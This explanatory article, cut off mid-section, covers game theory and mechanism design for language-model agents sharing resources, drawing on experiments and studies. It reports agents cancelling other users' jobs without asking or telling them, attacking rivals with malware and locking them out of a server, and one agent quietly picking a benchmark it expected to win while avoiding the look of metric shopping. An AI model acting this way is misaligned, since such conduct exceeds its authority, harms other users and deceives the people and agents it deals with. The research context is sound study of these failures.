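# Commitment and mechanism design among language-model agents that share resources

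## What problem do agents face when they share a resource but serve different people?

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, pursues a task over many steps by running commands, using other software and sending messages. It acts for a user, the person who gives it instructions. Companies now run many agents at once, often on the same machines, and agents working for different users can need the same things. A shared resource is anything that several agents use but cannot all have in full, such as computing time, a budget, a codebase or a stock of fish. The agents can fight over it or agree on a rule for dividing it. Even if they agree, they may not keep to the rule, and it may not suit the users, who usually had no part in making it.

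*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a February 2025 report from the Cooperative AI Foundation, distinguishes three kinds of failure. Miscoordination happens when agents with the same goal get in each other's way. Conflict happens when agents have different goals, and collusion happens when they cooperate in ways that harm outsiders, as sellers do when they fix prices. Agents that divide a resource on behalf of different users start from conflict, and a deal between them can still end in collusion if it harms someone else.

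### One night of computing, two users

Suppose a small company rents computing time for one night. Maya, an analyst, has an agent that must produce a sales forecast. Tom, an engineer, has an agent that must test new software. Each job can be done in part of the night, but more time improves the result. Each agent must choose without seeing what the other does. It can restrain itself and submit only its most important runs, or grab and fill the queue with every run it could use. If both grab, their jobs crowd each other out and many never finish. The numbers below show how much the night's work is worth to each user, with Maya's first.

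| | Tom's agent restrains | Tom's agent grabs |
|---|---|---|
| **Maya's agent restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Maya's agent grabs** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose Maya's agent cares only about Maya's payoff. If Tom's agent shows restraint, Maya gets 5 if her agent grabs and 3 if it shows restraint. If Tom's agent grabs, she gets 1 if her agent grabs and nothing if it shows restraint. Grabbing is better for her in both cases. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tests language models in such games, calls an action like restraint strictly dominated, meaning that another action gives the player a higher payoff whatever the others do. The same reasoning applies to Tom's agent, so both agents grab, and each user gets 1 instead of the 3 each would have had if both agents had shown restraint.

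This is a social dilemma, in which each participant gains by taking more, but all do worse if everyone does so. The two-player version above is the prisoner's dilemma. Restraint lowers the payoff to an agent's own user by 1 or 2, depending on what the other agent does, and raises the other user's payoff by 3 or 4.

The cell in which both agents grab is also the table's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no participant can gain by changing its own choice alone. If only Maya's agent switched to restraint, its payoff would drop from 1 to 0. The cell with 3 for each is not an equilibrium, because either agent could raise its payoff to 5 by grabbing. An equilibrium can therefore be worse for everyone than another set of choices.

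The disagreement outcome is what each participant gets if they agree on no rule, here 1 for each user. Neither agent has reason to accept a deal that leaves its user with less, but many deals give both users more. The agents could restrain themselves every night, for 3 each. They could also agree that Tom's agent may grab one night in four while Maya's always restrains, which gives Tom an average of 3.5 and Maya 2.25. Maya still does better than with no deal until Tom's agent grabs two nights in three, when she is back to 1 and he averages about 4.3. Both agents therefore have an interest in reaching some agreement, but their interests conflict over which one.

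### Why a bare promise changes nothing

The simplest agreement would be for each agent to message the other, promising to restrain itself tonight. Game theorists call such a promise cheap talk because there is no penalty for making or breaking it. The payoffs in the table stay the same, so grabbing still gets Maya 5 instead of 3 if the other agent restrains itself, and 1 instead of 0 if it grabs.

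Tom's agent cannot learn anything from the promise either, because Maya's agent would send the same message whether it planned to grab or to restrain itself. In both cases Maya does better if Tom's agent restrains itself. She gets 5 instead of 1 if her agent grabs, and 3 instead of 0 if it restrains itself. This assumes a purely self-interested player. The payoffs are different for a player that minds breaking its word, and it takes experiments to find out whether language models mind breaking theirs.

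A commitment is a promise to act in a stated way later. It is binding only if something, called a commitment device, prevents or penalises breaking it. The device may be a contract with payments, published code that will run as written, or a mediator, which is a third party that follows a published rule to act for participants who choose to delegate their decision to it.

The two agents could sign a contract under which an agent that grabs forfeits 3. Grabbing then yields 2 against a restrained opponent, where restraint yields 3, and −2 against a grabber, where restraint yields 0. Restraint is now the better choice in both cases, so neither agent incurs the fine. The fine must exceed 2 for restraint to be the better choice whatever the other agent does. If it is below 1, grabbing remains the better choice in both cases. If it is between 1 and 2, each agent does best to grab when the other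 restrains and to restrain when the other grabs, so one user may still end up with nothing.

The American economist Thomas Schelling made binding oneself a subject of its own. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he recalled that the idea came to him in graduate school from reviews of the founding book of game theory, which he had not read. His main statement of it is *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956), later the second chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). His best-known example shows how a buyer can gain by giving up some of his own options. A house is worth $20,000 to the buyer, who makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Once the seller knows of the bet, she can take $16,000 or lose the sale.

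Schelling saw that a representative can serve the same purpose. If a board authorises its agent to pay no more than $16,000 and cannot meet again for months, the agent cannot offer more. Suppose Tom instructs his agent to accept no deal that gives it fewer than three grabbing nights in five, and then goes to bed, and Maya's agent can verify all this. Maya gets an average of 1.2 if her agent accepts and 1 if it refuses, so it should accept. But Maya could have left similar instructions, in which case the agents cannot agree and both users get 1. Schelling described the same accident between two bargainers who each post a final offer before the other's letter arrives.

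So an agent can serve its user by binding itself to take less, which makes the 3, 3 outcome possible, or by binding itself to accept no less than a fixed share, which can push the other user down towards the floor. Schelling used the word "promise" only for a commitment made to the other party in the bargain, and thought it necessary "whenever an agreement leaves any incentive to cheat". He pointed out that corporations benefit from having the right to be sued, because nobody would lend to a company that no court could force to keep its promises.

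Where no court was available, he suggested splitting a large exchange into small steps so that neither side ever risks much on the other's good faith. He also warned that people can enforce only what they can observe. "Submit only the runs that matter most" is therefore a poor clause for the two agents' contract, since Tom's agent cannot tell which runs matter to Maya. "Use at most five hours" is cruder, but the agents can check compliance in a log.

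### Choosing the rule

A cap on hours is a simple mechanism, a rule that turns what the participants do or report into an allocation of the resource. Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how to choose such rules. Leonid Hurwicz, who founded the field, shared the 2007 Nobel prize in economics for it with Eric Maskin and Roger Myerson. Maskin's prize lecture, *Mechanism Design* (2007), calls it the "engineering" side of economic theory, in which the theorist starts from the outcome that people want and looks for an institution that would produce it. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (Novikov, 2026) formally defines a mechanism as a set of messages that each participant may send and a function that assigns an outcome to every combination of messages.

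The problem arises because the agents serve different people. Suppose the night has ten hours, and Maya's job can use four of them and Tom's eight. Under a rule that divides the hours in proportion to what each agent requests, honest requests give Maya 3⅓ hours and Tom 6⅔. If Maya's agent asks for eight instead, it gets five, which is enough to finish her job. Tom's agent then has good reason to ask for more too, and soon neither request shows how much time the job can use.

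Under a different rule, each agent has a claim to five hours, and any of those hours it does not request go to the other. Maya's agent asks for four hours and gets four. Tom's gets six, whether it asks for eight or eighty. Exaggerating no longer helps either agent. Economists call a rule incentive compatible if participants can do no better than report truthfully. Hurwicz introduced the idea in the early 1970s.

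A contest allocates a resource based on performance instead of requests, giving all of it, or larger shares, to the agents that perform best or spend the most on a stated measure. In a bake-off, for example, each agent builds its own version of something, and the version that scores best on a benchmark is kept. Some runs in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) ended this way, where each of three agents had orders to rewrite the same server in a different programming language.

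Mechanism design usually assumes a designer outside the game who can impose the rule. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied people who had no such designer or did not wait for one. "Reflections on the Commons" (Ostrom, 1990), the opening chapter of her book *Governing the Commons*, starts from the same dilemma as the agents', with different numbers. Two herders share a meadow. If both keep their herds within what the meadow can feed, each earns 10; if both overgraze, each earns 0; if only one overgrazes, he earns 11 and the other loses 1.

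The standard remedy was a government that fines overgrazing. Ostrom worked out what happens if the government sometimes fines the wrong herder. If a fine of 2 always falls on the guilty, restraint is each herder's best choice. But if the government judges each herder correctly only 70% of the time, it misses some offenders and fines some innocent herders. Overgrazing is then the better choice again, and each herder ends up with −1.4, which is worse than with no government. In her example, the fine works only if the government is right more than 75% of the time. An automatic penalty for agents that hog a server would have the same problem if errors in its logs often led it to penalize the wrong agent.

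She also described cases in which the users of a resource wrote the rule themselves. In the early 1970s about a hundred fishers at Alanya in Turkey were competing, at times violently, for the best spots along the coast. Members of the local cooperative experimented for more than a decade before they had a system. Every September the fishers list the usable sites and draw lots for them. From then until January each boat moves one site east every day, and after January one site west, so that everyone gets a turn at the good places. The fisher whose turn it is arrives early and will notice an intruder, so policing takes almost no extra effort. The fishers settled the few breaches at the coffeehouse.

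Ostrom objected to the assumption that people in a dilemma can never change its rules. She did not offer contracts written by the herders themselves as a general solution, because herders can misjudge how much grazing the meadow can support and their monitoring can break down.

### How language-model agents differ from the players of theory

In game theory, players choose from a fixed list of actions, and theorists assume that nothing players tell each other is binding unless the game explicitly provides for binding agreements. Language-model agents negotiate in ordinary language, so they can propose any rule they can describe, including a rota like Alanya's, and argue that it is fair. They can also leave its terms vague. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026), a simulation study of trading agents, assumes that promises in natural language are easy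 to make and impossible to verify.

Developers also train models to be helpful and honest, unlike the self-interested player that theory assumes. Honesty might lead Maya's agent to keep a promise even when breaking it would help her, but helpfulness could lead the agent to break it. Models' behavior seems to depend a good deal on what the prompt tells them about their goal. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026), groups of six agents could pay into a common pool over ten rounds; if the pool missed its target, a catastrophe might wipe out everyone's savings. Four of the five models tested paid in even when the risk of catastrophe was zero and paying could only lose them money. Yet in dilemmas played once, all the models that Tewolde and colleagues tested defected, which is the equivalent of grabbing.

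The games differ, and so do the instructions. Huynh and colleagues' basic prompt did not include the player's goal and told the group that it "must" reach the target. When the prompt was changed to add that only the player's own final cash mattered, most models contributed less at zero risk. Neutral wording alone did not have this effect. An agent told to get Maya the best forecast it can has an instruction somewhere between these two prompts, so neither result applies to it directly.

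Rival agents may also be copies of one model. If Maya's agent could be certain that Tom's would choose exactly as it did, only the 3, 3 and 1, 1 outcomes would be possible, and restraint would be the better choice. But the copies have different users and instructions, so a match is never certain, and their similarity can just as easily lead them both to 1, 1. When Anthropic ran a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which agents could talk, they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time. In another Anthropic experiment, 18 of 30 agents building a game together gave their separate code branches the same name.

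Agents also differ from people in what they remember. An agent works from the text in front of it, so a promise broken last week has no effect on it unless somebody stores a record and shows it to the agent. An operator can also copy an agent or move it to other work at will. Anthropic observed that agents enter the market with "no reputation to lose", no court and no colleague who remembers them. These conditions remove much of what kept the Alanya fishers honest. They also weaken Schelling's small steps, which work only if each side remembers how the last one went.

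Finally, the payoffs in the table belong to Maya and Tom, and the agents only act for them. The dilemma remains even when each agent serves its user faithfully. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) warn in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* that competent agents acting rationally for their principals, the people they represent, can produce poor collective outcomes. An agent can also fail its user by conceding hours she needed to avoid a dispute. Schelling noted that a representative may have incentives of his own, and that these can be useful. An insurer, for example, can threaten to sue more credibly than the motorist it covers because it has a reputation to protect. Maya's agent has habits that its developer gave it. If these include a tendency to split things equally, Tom's agent may well know that before the bargaining starts, especially if it runs on the same model.

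## What happens when agents share a resource without an agreed rule?

Maya and Tom's night of computing closely resembles an experiment in *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026). Between four and sixteen simulated researchers share one overnight budget of tokens, the small units of text that providers use to measure a language model's work. Each researcher has jobs to finish by morning, but together the jobs need more tokens than the budget holds, so some have to stop. The researchers tell their agents about deadlines and consequences but never rank their jobs against anyone else's, so the agents have to infer which jobs matter most.

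Paliskara and colleagues compared three arrangements. A coordinator is a single agent that serves all the users. In a silent team, each user has a separate agent, and the agents cannot message each other. A messaging team is the same except that the agents can exchange messages. Any agent can pause or cancel any job, whoever owns it. The score is the total value of the jobs finished by morning, as a percentage of the total under the best possible plan.

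In one four-user scenario, Nadia has 40 test runs that executives need on Monday to decide on a launch. Viktor has ten experiments for a paper, and the later ones add less than the first few. Omar has 40 routine checks and does not mind losing some. Rosa has a large build that could wait until Friday. The jobs need 288 million tokens, the budget is 100 million, and all the jobs start automatically within about 25 minutes. If no agent steps in, the budget runs out when the jobs are about a third done, and an unfinished job is worth nothing. Slowing every job equally would have the same result. Cancelling all of Omar's and Rosa's jobs would leave enough for all of Nadia's runs and five of Viktor's experiments.

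Silent teams of Claude Opus 5 agents reached 7% of the best possible value, averaged over 25 such scenarios. This is roughly the users' disagreement outcome. Messaging teams reached 30% and the coordinator 64%. For the smaller Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 2%, 12% and 32%.

The researchers repeated the comparison with three other shared resources. In a merge queue, four users each want a code fix in a software release, but the test machines cannot check every fix before the deadline. In a clinic with a full calendar, between 17 and 52 callers each have an agent, and booking an urgent patient means moving a routine one. In the last setting, personal assistants arrange a group food order or a trip, and one user's request changes what the others can have. The first figure in each cell is for Opus 5, the second for Sonnet 5.

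| Shared resource | Measure | Coordinator | Messaging team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget | Share of best possible value | 64%, 32% | 30%, 12% |
| Merge queue | Share of best possible value | 92%, 93% | 81%, 78% |
| Clinic calendar, facts spread over several calls | Urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 85%, 60% | 70%, 45% |
| Group order or trip | User's request honoured | 88%, 75% | 44%, 37% |

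All but the three merge-queue scenarios make up a benchmark called MAMUBench, with 74 scenarios in total.

Conflicting interests explain only part of these gaps. The coordinator also has every user's request, while a team's agents must pass that information to one another. In the clinic, the researchers tested the effect of this difference by letting each patient give all the facts in a single call. The gap then nearly closed for Sonnet 5 (89% against 85%) but stayed at 12 points for Opus 5. Agents can also perform much worse when they work together, even without rival users. *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork*, an article from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, describes CooperBench, a study in which the best coding agents lost nearly half their capability when two of them shared the work.

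Newer models cope better with some shared resources. When Anthropic had swarms of up to 80 agents build a game in one codebase, the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 submitted hundreds of conflicting changes and then abandoned most of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, but largely by avoiding each other's files. Of the five models, only Sonnet 5 both shared files and got its changes accepted. Teams of the same model reached 12% on the token budget, where each agent had a different user to satisfy and no agent was responsible for refusing requests.

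### Restraint is not allocation

In larger teams, many agents on the token budget did nothing. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever took an action fell from 66% to 10%, and for GPT-5.6-sol, an OpenAI model, it fell from 82% to 25%. Using a regression, Paliskara and colleagues found that the larger teams' lower scores were associated with low participation, late starts and especially tokens spent on jobs that never finished. They did not vary these factors separately, so the regression cannot show which caused the lower scores.

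GPT and Qwen agents did act, killing or pausing other users' jobs between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run without asking or telling their owners. Runs with such takeovers usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without them, because the takeovers freed up tokens. The counts are approximate because the researchers used Sonnet 5 to judge whether the owner had agreed or been told, and did not check its judgments against people's.

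Sonnet 5 took over a job about once in every two runs, while Opus 5 never did. Opus 5 also spread the results more evenly among the users than Sonnet 5 or the GPT models, but its teams still wasted most of the night. Restraint by both sides is enough to produce the good outcome in the prisoner's dilemma, but with a shared token budget, someone also has to decide whose jobs stop. If an agent leaves everyone's jobs running, they use up the budget on work that will never finish.

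Similarly, when Opus 5's agents in the clinic failed to book an urgent patient in time, they had usually offered a later day instead of moving a routine appointment (75% of missed patients when the facts came in one call, and 57% when they came in several). Messaging did not help either. Opus 5's silent teams, which could still read shared patient notes, succeeded in 81% of cases, against 69.5% for messaging teams in the same runs.

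Opus 5 was not always restrained. In one of the food orders, Darius, who has coeliac disease, asks for two inexpensive side dishes so that his colleagues can eat properly within a $92 limit. Opus 5 teams averaged 3.4 edits per run that went against this request and left his order worse. Across all the group orders and trips, 72% of Opus 5's team runs included at least one edit that went against a person's request and left that person with a worse result. Agents with contradictory instructions can go as far as sabotaging each other, as they did in Anthropic's three-language server runs.

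### What repaired the teams

The first remedy was a team lead, an extra agent with no jobs of its own. In some versions only the lead could change jobs, and in others it could only advise. Every version beat the leaderless team at every team size, by 13 to 57 percentage points. Leads told to rank jobs strictly by value per token even beat the coordinator in teams of four and eight. But that comparison favors those leads, because every lead was told to put the budget where it did the most good and not to aim for equal shares, while the coordinator's instructions ended with "Do your best for everyone." The researchers also had to discard many of the Sonnet 5 runs because of provider errors, including 227 of 500 in one of the main versions.

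The merge queue tests the effect of a lead separately from the effect of a rule. In its hardest scenario, one machine has 105 minutes for 130 minutes of testing, so at least one fix has to miss the release. Adding a lead with no guidance lowered the score from 65% to 38% for Opus 5 and from 55% to 44% for Sonnet 5. Without any lead, Opus 5 agents reached 97% once they knew the release manager's order of priority. Sonnet 5 agents reached only 67% with the order alone, but 95% when the owner of the last fix was also told to stand down. That extra instruction seemed to hurt Opus 5, which scored 83% with it, but each of these priority-order figures comes from only four or five runs, so differences of this size may be noise.

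A stated order works because someone outside the group has already decided whose work matters most. Agents that meet by chance on a server may have nobody to make that decision. When the researchers instead used a charter to instruct the agents to agree on an order themselves, based on value per minute of testing, Opus 5 improved to 81% and Sonnet 5 barely changed, at 58%.

The clinic's agents needed to be instructed to displace someone. The researchers told them never to offer an urgent patient an alternative to a same-day visit, to act on facts that came through another caller, and to book before ending the call. The success rate then rose from 70.5% to 95.3% for Opus 5 and from 65.3% to 91.8% for Sonnet 5. Both of the higher rates are well above the coordinators' scores, but the coordinators did not have the extra instructions.

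In the groups of personal assistants, the agent that placed the order had been sent the user's request in 94–99% of completed runs, but had it in context when it paid in only 47–67%. Groups honoured the request 56–68% of the time when it was in context by then, and 19–36% when it was not. The researchers reran failed runs with a check in the ordering software that blocked payment while the paying agent had unread messages. This fixed 73% of Opus 5's failures and 62% of Sonnet 5's. Rerunning them without the check fixed 45.5% and 30%, and letting only a designated lead pay did no better than this plain rerun.

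Written house rules helped teams honour the request, but less than coordinators did. The rules told agents not to pay until everyone had something in the order and not to change another person's items without asking that person's agent. With the rules in their instructions, Opus 5 teams honoured the request in 58% of runs instead of 44%, and Sonnet 5 teams in 61% instead of 37%. More than 90% of the harmful edits to other people's items still came before any message from the owner's agent.

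### When identical agents choose alike

Agents can also overload a shared resource when they all adopt the same strategy at once. Anthropic asked agents to manage job queues on a system with limited bandwidth and gave them no other way to coordinate. They soon wrote background programs that submitted requests 30 times a second to get their own jobs through. In one run the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs, or about one in 20,000. Anthropic gives figures only for that run, so it may be an extreme case. When others send requests often, an agent gains by sending more, and other agents built on the same model will reach the same conclusion. Willis and colleagues cite a similar case outside the laboratory, in which crawlers collecting training data for language models made so many requests to small code-hosting sites that some of the sites went down.

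The opposite failure is deadlock, in which every agent holds one resource and waits for another. The standard illustration is Edsger Dijkstra's dining philosophers problem. Five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If they all pick up the left fork first, nobody can eat. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested language models in the role of the philosophers. When all five acted at once without talking, GPT-5.2 groups deadlocked in 25% of runs, Claude Opus 4.5 in 55%, Grok 4.1 in 70%, Llama 4 Maverick in 77% and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 90%. Players that chose their moves at random deadlocked in only 13%.

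With 20 to 30 runs per model, GPT-5.2's result is statistically indistinguishable from random play. The deadlock rate also understates how well the models did, since three of them, including GPT-5.2, served about 0.45 meals per turn, compared with 0.30 for the random players. Still, acting alike clearly hurt the models' play in a way that random players avoid.

Hasan and BusiReddyGari then tried remedies on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the worst performer. One round of messages before each move hardly helped, with deadlock in 87% of runs. Agents announced their plans simultaneously and could not revise them. With three rounds, none of the 20 runs deadlocked, although agents followed their stated plans only 76% of the time. A rule that had even-numbered philosophers reach for the right fork first and odd-numbered ones for the left worked just as well without messages. Remembering earlier turns made no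 detectable difference.

When the philosophers took turns, most models never deadlocked, but groups of Claude Opus 4.5 agents still got stuck in 60% of runs because they kept choosing to wait. Newer models have replaced all of these, and the remedies might work differently on them.

Thinking harder about each other often doesn't help agents avoid collisions. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Theory of Scene*. An agent that tries to predict an identical partner mostly reproduces its own reasoning, so both agents react to the same prediction in the same way. In their tests, agents predicted their partner's choice with more than 90% accuracy when they had to choose the same object, but with only about 30% accuracy when they had to choose different ones. Calling one agent "Leader" and the other "Follower" did not help, because the labels did not specify who should take what.

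Randomness separates identical agents, but not reliably. Suppose $N$ agents each pick one of $K$ objects at random, all with the same probabilities. The chance that they all pick different ones is highest when every object is equally likely, and then it equals

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{K}\right)\left(1-\frac{2}{K}\right)\cdots\left(1-\frac{N-1}{K}\right).$$

If agents each choose one of eight objects at random, the chance that they all choose different objects is 7/8 for two agents but only about one in five for five agents. Yuan and colleagues instead had each agent use information visible to all of them to work out a division of labour for the whole team, then take the part assigned to its own label. The agents reasoned alike, so they tended to arrive at the same division. Success in dividing up or jointly taking objects rose from 71% to nearly 100%. This approach relies on the same similarity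 that causes collisions, so it should work less well among agents built on different models. It also assumes a common goal, whereas agents serving different users might each derive a division that favours their own user.

### A stock that can run out

Unlike a token budget that expires overnight, a fish stock grows back if the agents leave enough of it. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduces GovSim, a simulation of this problem. Five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately and at the same time, then see what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit, so the group can take 50 tons a month from a full lake indefinitely, or ten tons each. If the stock falls below five tons, it never recovers.

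The researchers tested fifteen models on the lake and on two equivalent problems, a pasture and a river that factories pollute. The best model, GPT-4o, sustained the resource for all twelve months in 53% of runs. Most models never did, and the smallest used up the resource in the first month. Letting the agents talk reduced overuse by 21%. Adding a newcomer told to care only about its own profit cut GPT-4o's survival rate to 33%, although in some runs the other agents persuaded it to catch less.

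Piatti and colleagues attributed the collapses mainly to the agents' failure to work out how their catches would affect the lake. A later replication, *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025), supports this. It ran only the fishery, three times per model. GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 lasted all twelve months in every run. GPT-4o-mini agents emptied the lake in the first month by dividing the fish equally, taking exactly 20 tons each. When the prompt added that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount, the same model lasted the year and caught the maximum possible. Piatti and colleagues had presented this prompt as a form of moral reasoning based on the question "what if everybody did this?" But it also gives the agents the safe limit, so the improvement may come as much from knowing that number as from moral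 reasoning.

The replication also tested groups that mixed models. One GPT-4o-mini agent among four DeepSeek-V3 agents overfished at first, then agreed to ten tons after the others explained the problem, and the lake survived. With three GPT-4o-mini agents and two DeepSeek-V3 agents, the lake was empty before the first conversation, so the agents had no chance to persuade each other to fish less.

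The description of the task also mattered. Nearly every model succeeded when housemates had to remove accumulating rubbish instead of sharing out fish, although the mathematics was the same. Some groups discussed taking turns, as the fishers of Alanya did, but no group had discussed this in the fishing version. Curvo and colleagues suggest that the models had picked up the human habit of rotating household chores.

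The models in these two studies are now old, and their failures are weak evidence of what current models can do. More recent work has changed the game. When Yuan and colleagues removed the discussions, agents that worked out a shared division of labour gained 400 in total, compared with 207 for agents that tried to predict each other. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) let five agents propose rules and vote on them, and the software carried out whatever passed. This raised the share of communities that survived intact by 22.5 percentage points when fish were plentiful, but gave no advantage when the lake could not feed all five agents. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) drops GovSim's assumption of equal rights by letting one agent take everything left in the pool.

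### From five agents to hundreds

Real shared services may have hundreds of users whose agents never meet. Running that many language models through a long game is expensive, so Willis and colleagues asked each model to describe a strategy once, in words, and then turn it into a short program. They could then play the programs against each other in groups of 4 to 256. They used three small models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, and asked for selfish strategies and strategies that served the group.

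In one of their games, each player can keep a point or contribute it. The game doubles the contributions and divides them equally among all players. In a group of four, a contributor gets back half a point from its own contribution and loses the other half. In a group of 64, it gets back about 0.03 points and loses nearly the whole point. Each contribution still gives the group a net gain of one point, whatever the group's size.

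The researchers then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and attitude of those who earned more. In groups of four, the population's welfare ended up at 65% in the contribution game and 91% in a game about a renewable stock, where 0% is the worst possible result and 100% the best. In groups of 64, these figures fell to 4% and 15%, and between 81% and 91% of users settled on selfish strategies. This is probably because a small group sometimes consists entirely of cooperators, who do so well that others copy them. A group of 64 almost always contains some selfish players, who earn more than the cooperators in it.

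Larger groups do not always do worse. In the dining philosophers problem, doubling the number of philosophers to ten cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's deadlock rate from 90% to 10%, because they were much less likely to all hold one fork at once. Size is harmful when it dilutes each participant's stake in the outcome, as in the contribution game, or makes it easier to leave the decision to someone else, as may have happened with the token budget. The simulated users copied only success, with no loyalty to a product and nothing to discourage switching, so the results indicate a direction of pressure and are not a forecast. Their programs received only the number of others who had cooperated in the last round. The programs could not tell who had done what or send messages, so they had no way to agree on a rule.

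## Do agents devise contests and agreements on their own?

Agents that can write to each other sometimes agree on a rule that nobody gave them. The clearest case comes from Anthropic's experiment in which three agents each had orders to rewrite the same server in a different programming language. The agents consistently fought at first, but many groups later made peace, in several runs by holding a contest they had designed themselves.

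### Three languages for one server

Anthropic started three copies of the same Claude model, each on its own virtual machine, while a fourth machine ran a Python backend. Each copy had to port this backend to Rust, Go or TypeScript, and none knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic watched each group for four hours and ran 120 groups per model. 송 (2026) lists the six models as Sonnet 4.6 and 5, Opus 4.6 and 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 in *클로드 에이전트 3개 붙이자 자가복제 악성코드로 서로 공격*, a report for the Korean news site Wikitree.

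Maya's and Tom's agents could split the night, but here the backend could end up in only one language, so at most one of the three agents could carry out its orders. The situation resembles the game of chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other. Each wants the other to swerve, but a crash is worse for both than giving way.

All the models quickly assumed someone was deliberately obstructing them, and they attacked each other's work and server access with increasingly aggressive malware.

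Anthropic sorted the endings into four kinds. A run ended by force if one agent shut the others out of the server, in passivity if all but one agent refused to go on, and in a truce if all three agreed on a way to stop. The remaining runs had not settled when the four hours were up.

Most runs with the two oldest models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or were among the dozens still unresolved at the end. Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models mostly settled within two hours. With Mythos 5, about 118 of the 120 runs (98%) ended in a truce.

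That figure describes how the runs ended, but some were far from peaceful before then. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent locked the others out, then reversed the lockout and agreed to a truce. In its private reasoning, one Mythos Preview agent called such a lockout "potentially harmful to real colleagues" but weighed this against an endless fight that would leave the server unusable.

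The reversals are odd behaviour for a self-interested agent. An agent that has shut out its rivals can finish its job undisturbed, and it gives up that advantage by letting them back in. Exhaustion alone cannot explain these reversals, though it could explain a truce between evenly matched agents.

More capable models were not always more peaceful. Anthropic found that its Mythos-class models often locked out the other agents before they resolved anything productively, because a model that is better at carrying out its plans can also use force sooner. Anthropic attributes the escalation by Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 to their repeated failure to consider what the other agents were trying to do. An agent has reason to negotiate only if it recognizes that its rival is following different orders rather than sabotaging its work.

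In many of the successful runs, the agents left apologies in text files or in the notes attached to their code changes. They removed their malicious code, explained that their instructions conflicted and asked a human to step in. "I behaved badly," one Opus 4.8 agent wrote, adding that its peers had not. Such a truce leaves the choice of who gets the server to people, who can change the agents' instructions. It contains no rule for making that choice.

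### The bake-off

In several runs, groups of Mythos 5 agents chose a programming language themselves by proposing and holding a tournament to see which one gave the best application performance. Anthropic quotes the Rust agent's private reasoning from one of these runs, so readers can follow the agreement from proposal to concession.

The Rust agent planned to propose that all parties agree on an "objective, verifiable criterion" for choosing between the versions. Programmers value Rust for producing fast programs, and the agent expected that "Rust likely wins such a bake-off". It called the plan "self-serving but genuinely principled" and its "honest best path to a legitimate cutover", meaning a switch to Rust that the others would accept.

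The agent then looked for a measure that would seem neutral enough for the others to accept but would probably still favour Rust. It reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". Metric shopping means picking a measure because of the result it will give. The choice of measure can almost decide a contest before anyone runs a test.

According to 송, the Rust, Go and TypeScript agents agreed before running the benchmark that the losers would step back. Rust won, and the other two agents conceded the codebase to the Rust agent and abandoned their own users' requests.

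Self-interest more easily explains why the other two might agree to a contest than why they honoured the result. Suppose the TypeScript agent cares only about getting its own language onto the server. If it expects the fight to leave nobody with a working server, even a poor chance in a contest is an improvement. If it thinks it would win the fight one time in three, it should accept only a contest that gives it at least the same chance. But once it has lost the contest, conceding gets it nothing, while a new fight still offers one chance in three, so it would go back to fighting.

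Anthropic calls the arrangement a "self-negotiated commitment device", but it describes nothing that would have prevented or penalised further fighting. In game-theoretic terms, the losers seem to have kept a promise that nothing enforced. Perhaps Mythos 5 tends to keep its promises, or perhaps the losing agents ranked a working server above a ruined one, whichever agent won. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

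Anthropic also did not test whether the losers would still concede if they had more to lose. The agents had a task to complete, but no payment was at stake and no user complained afterward that the server was now in Rust. An agent that stood to lose its user's money might behave differently. Anthropic could test this by varying the stakes and keeping everything else the same.

The three agents in each run were also copies of one model, so an argument that one found "genuinely principled" was likely to appeal to the other two. Agents from different developers might not even agree on what counts as a fair benchmark, and Anthropic tested only Claude models.

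Nobody has published a count of the bake-offs. "Several" could mean a small part of the roughly 118 truces, and the 98% does not measure how often agents invent a contest. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* points out that the figure is not a guide to ordinary use either. The researchers deliberately gave the agents contradictory tasks and full administrative control of the server, which rarely occur together in practice. Anthropic says that behaviour in a real deployment inspired the experiment, but it does not describe that case.

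It is also uncertain how far the agents came up with the contest on their own. Their instructions did not mention one, and Anthropic calls the behaviour emergent. But a developer can train a model to make peace with other agents in general, and Anthropic's account does not cover how it trained Mythos 5. Even so, the particular agreement was new. The agents worked out from the situation who was competing for what, chose a test, ran it and acted on the result.

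### Sellers who agree on a minimum price

Rivals can reach an agreement much faster than this when they all profit from it. In another experiment, Anthropic had three to eight agents sell goods that they all bought at the same wholesale price, each aiming to make as much profit as possible. Economists call this kind of price competition a Bertrand game. If the goods are identical, customers buy from the cheapest seller, so each seller gains by slightly undercutting the others until hardly any profit is left.

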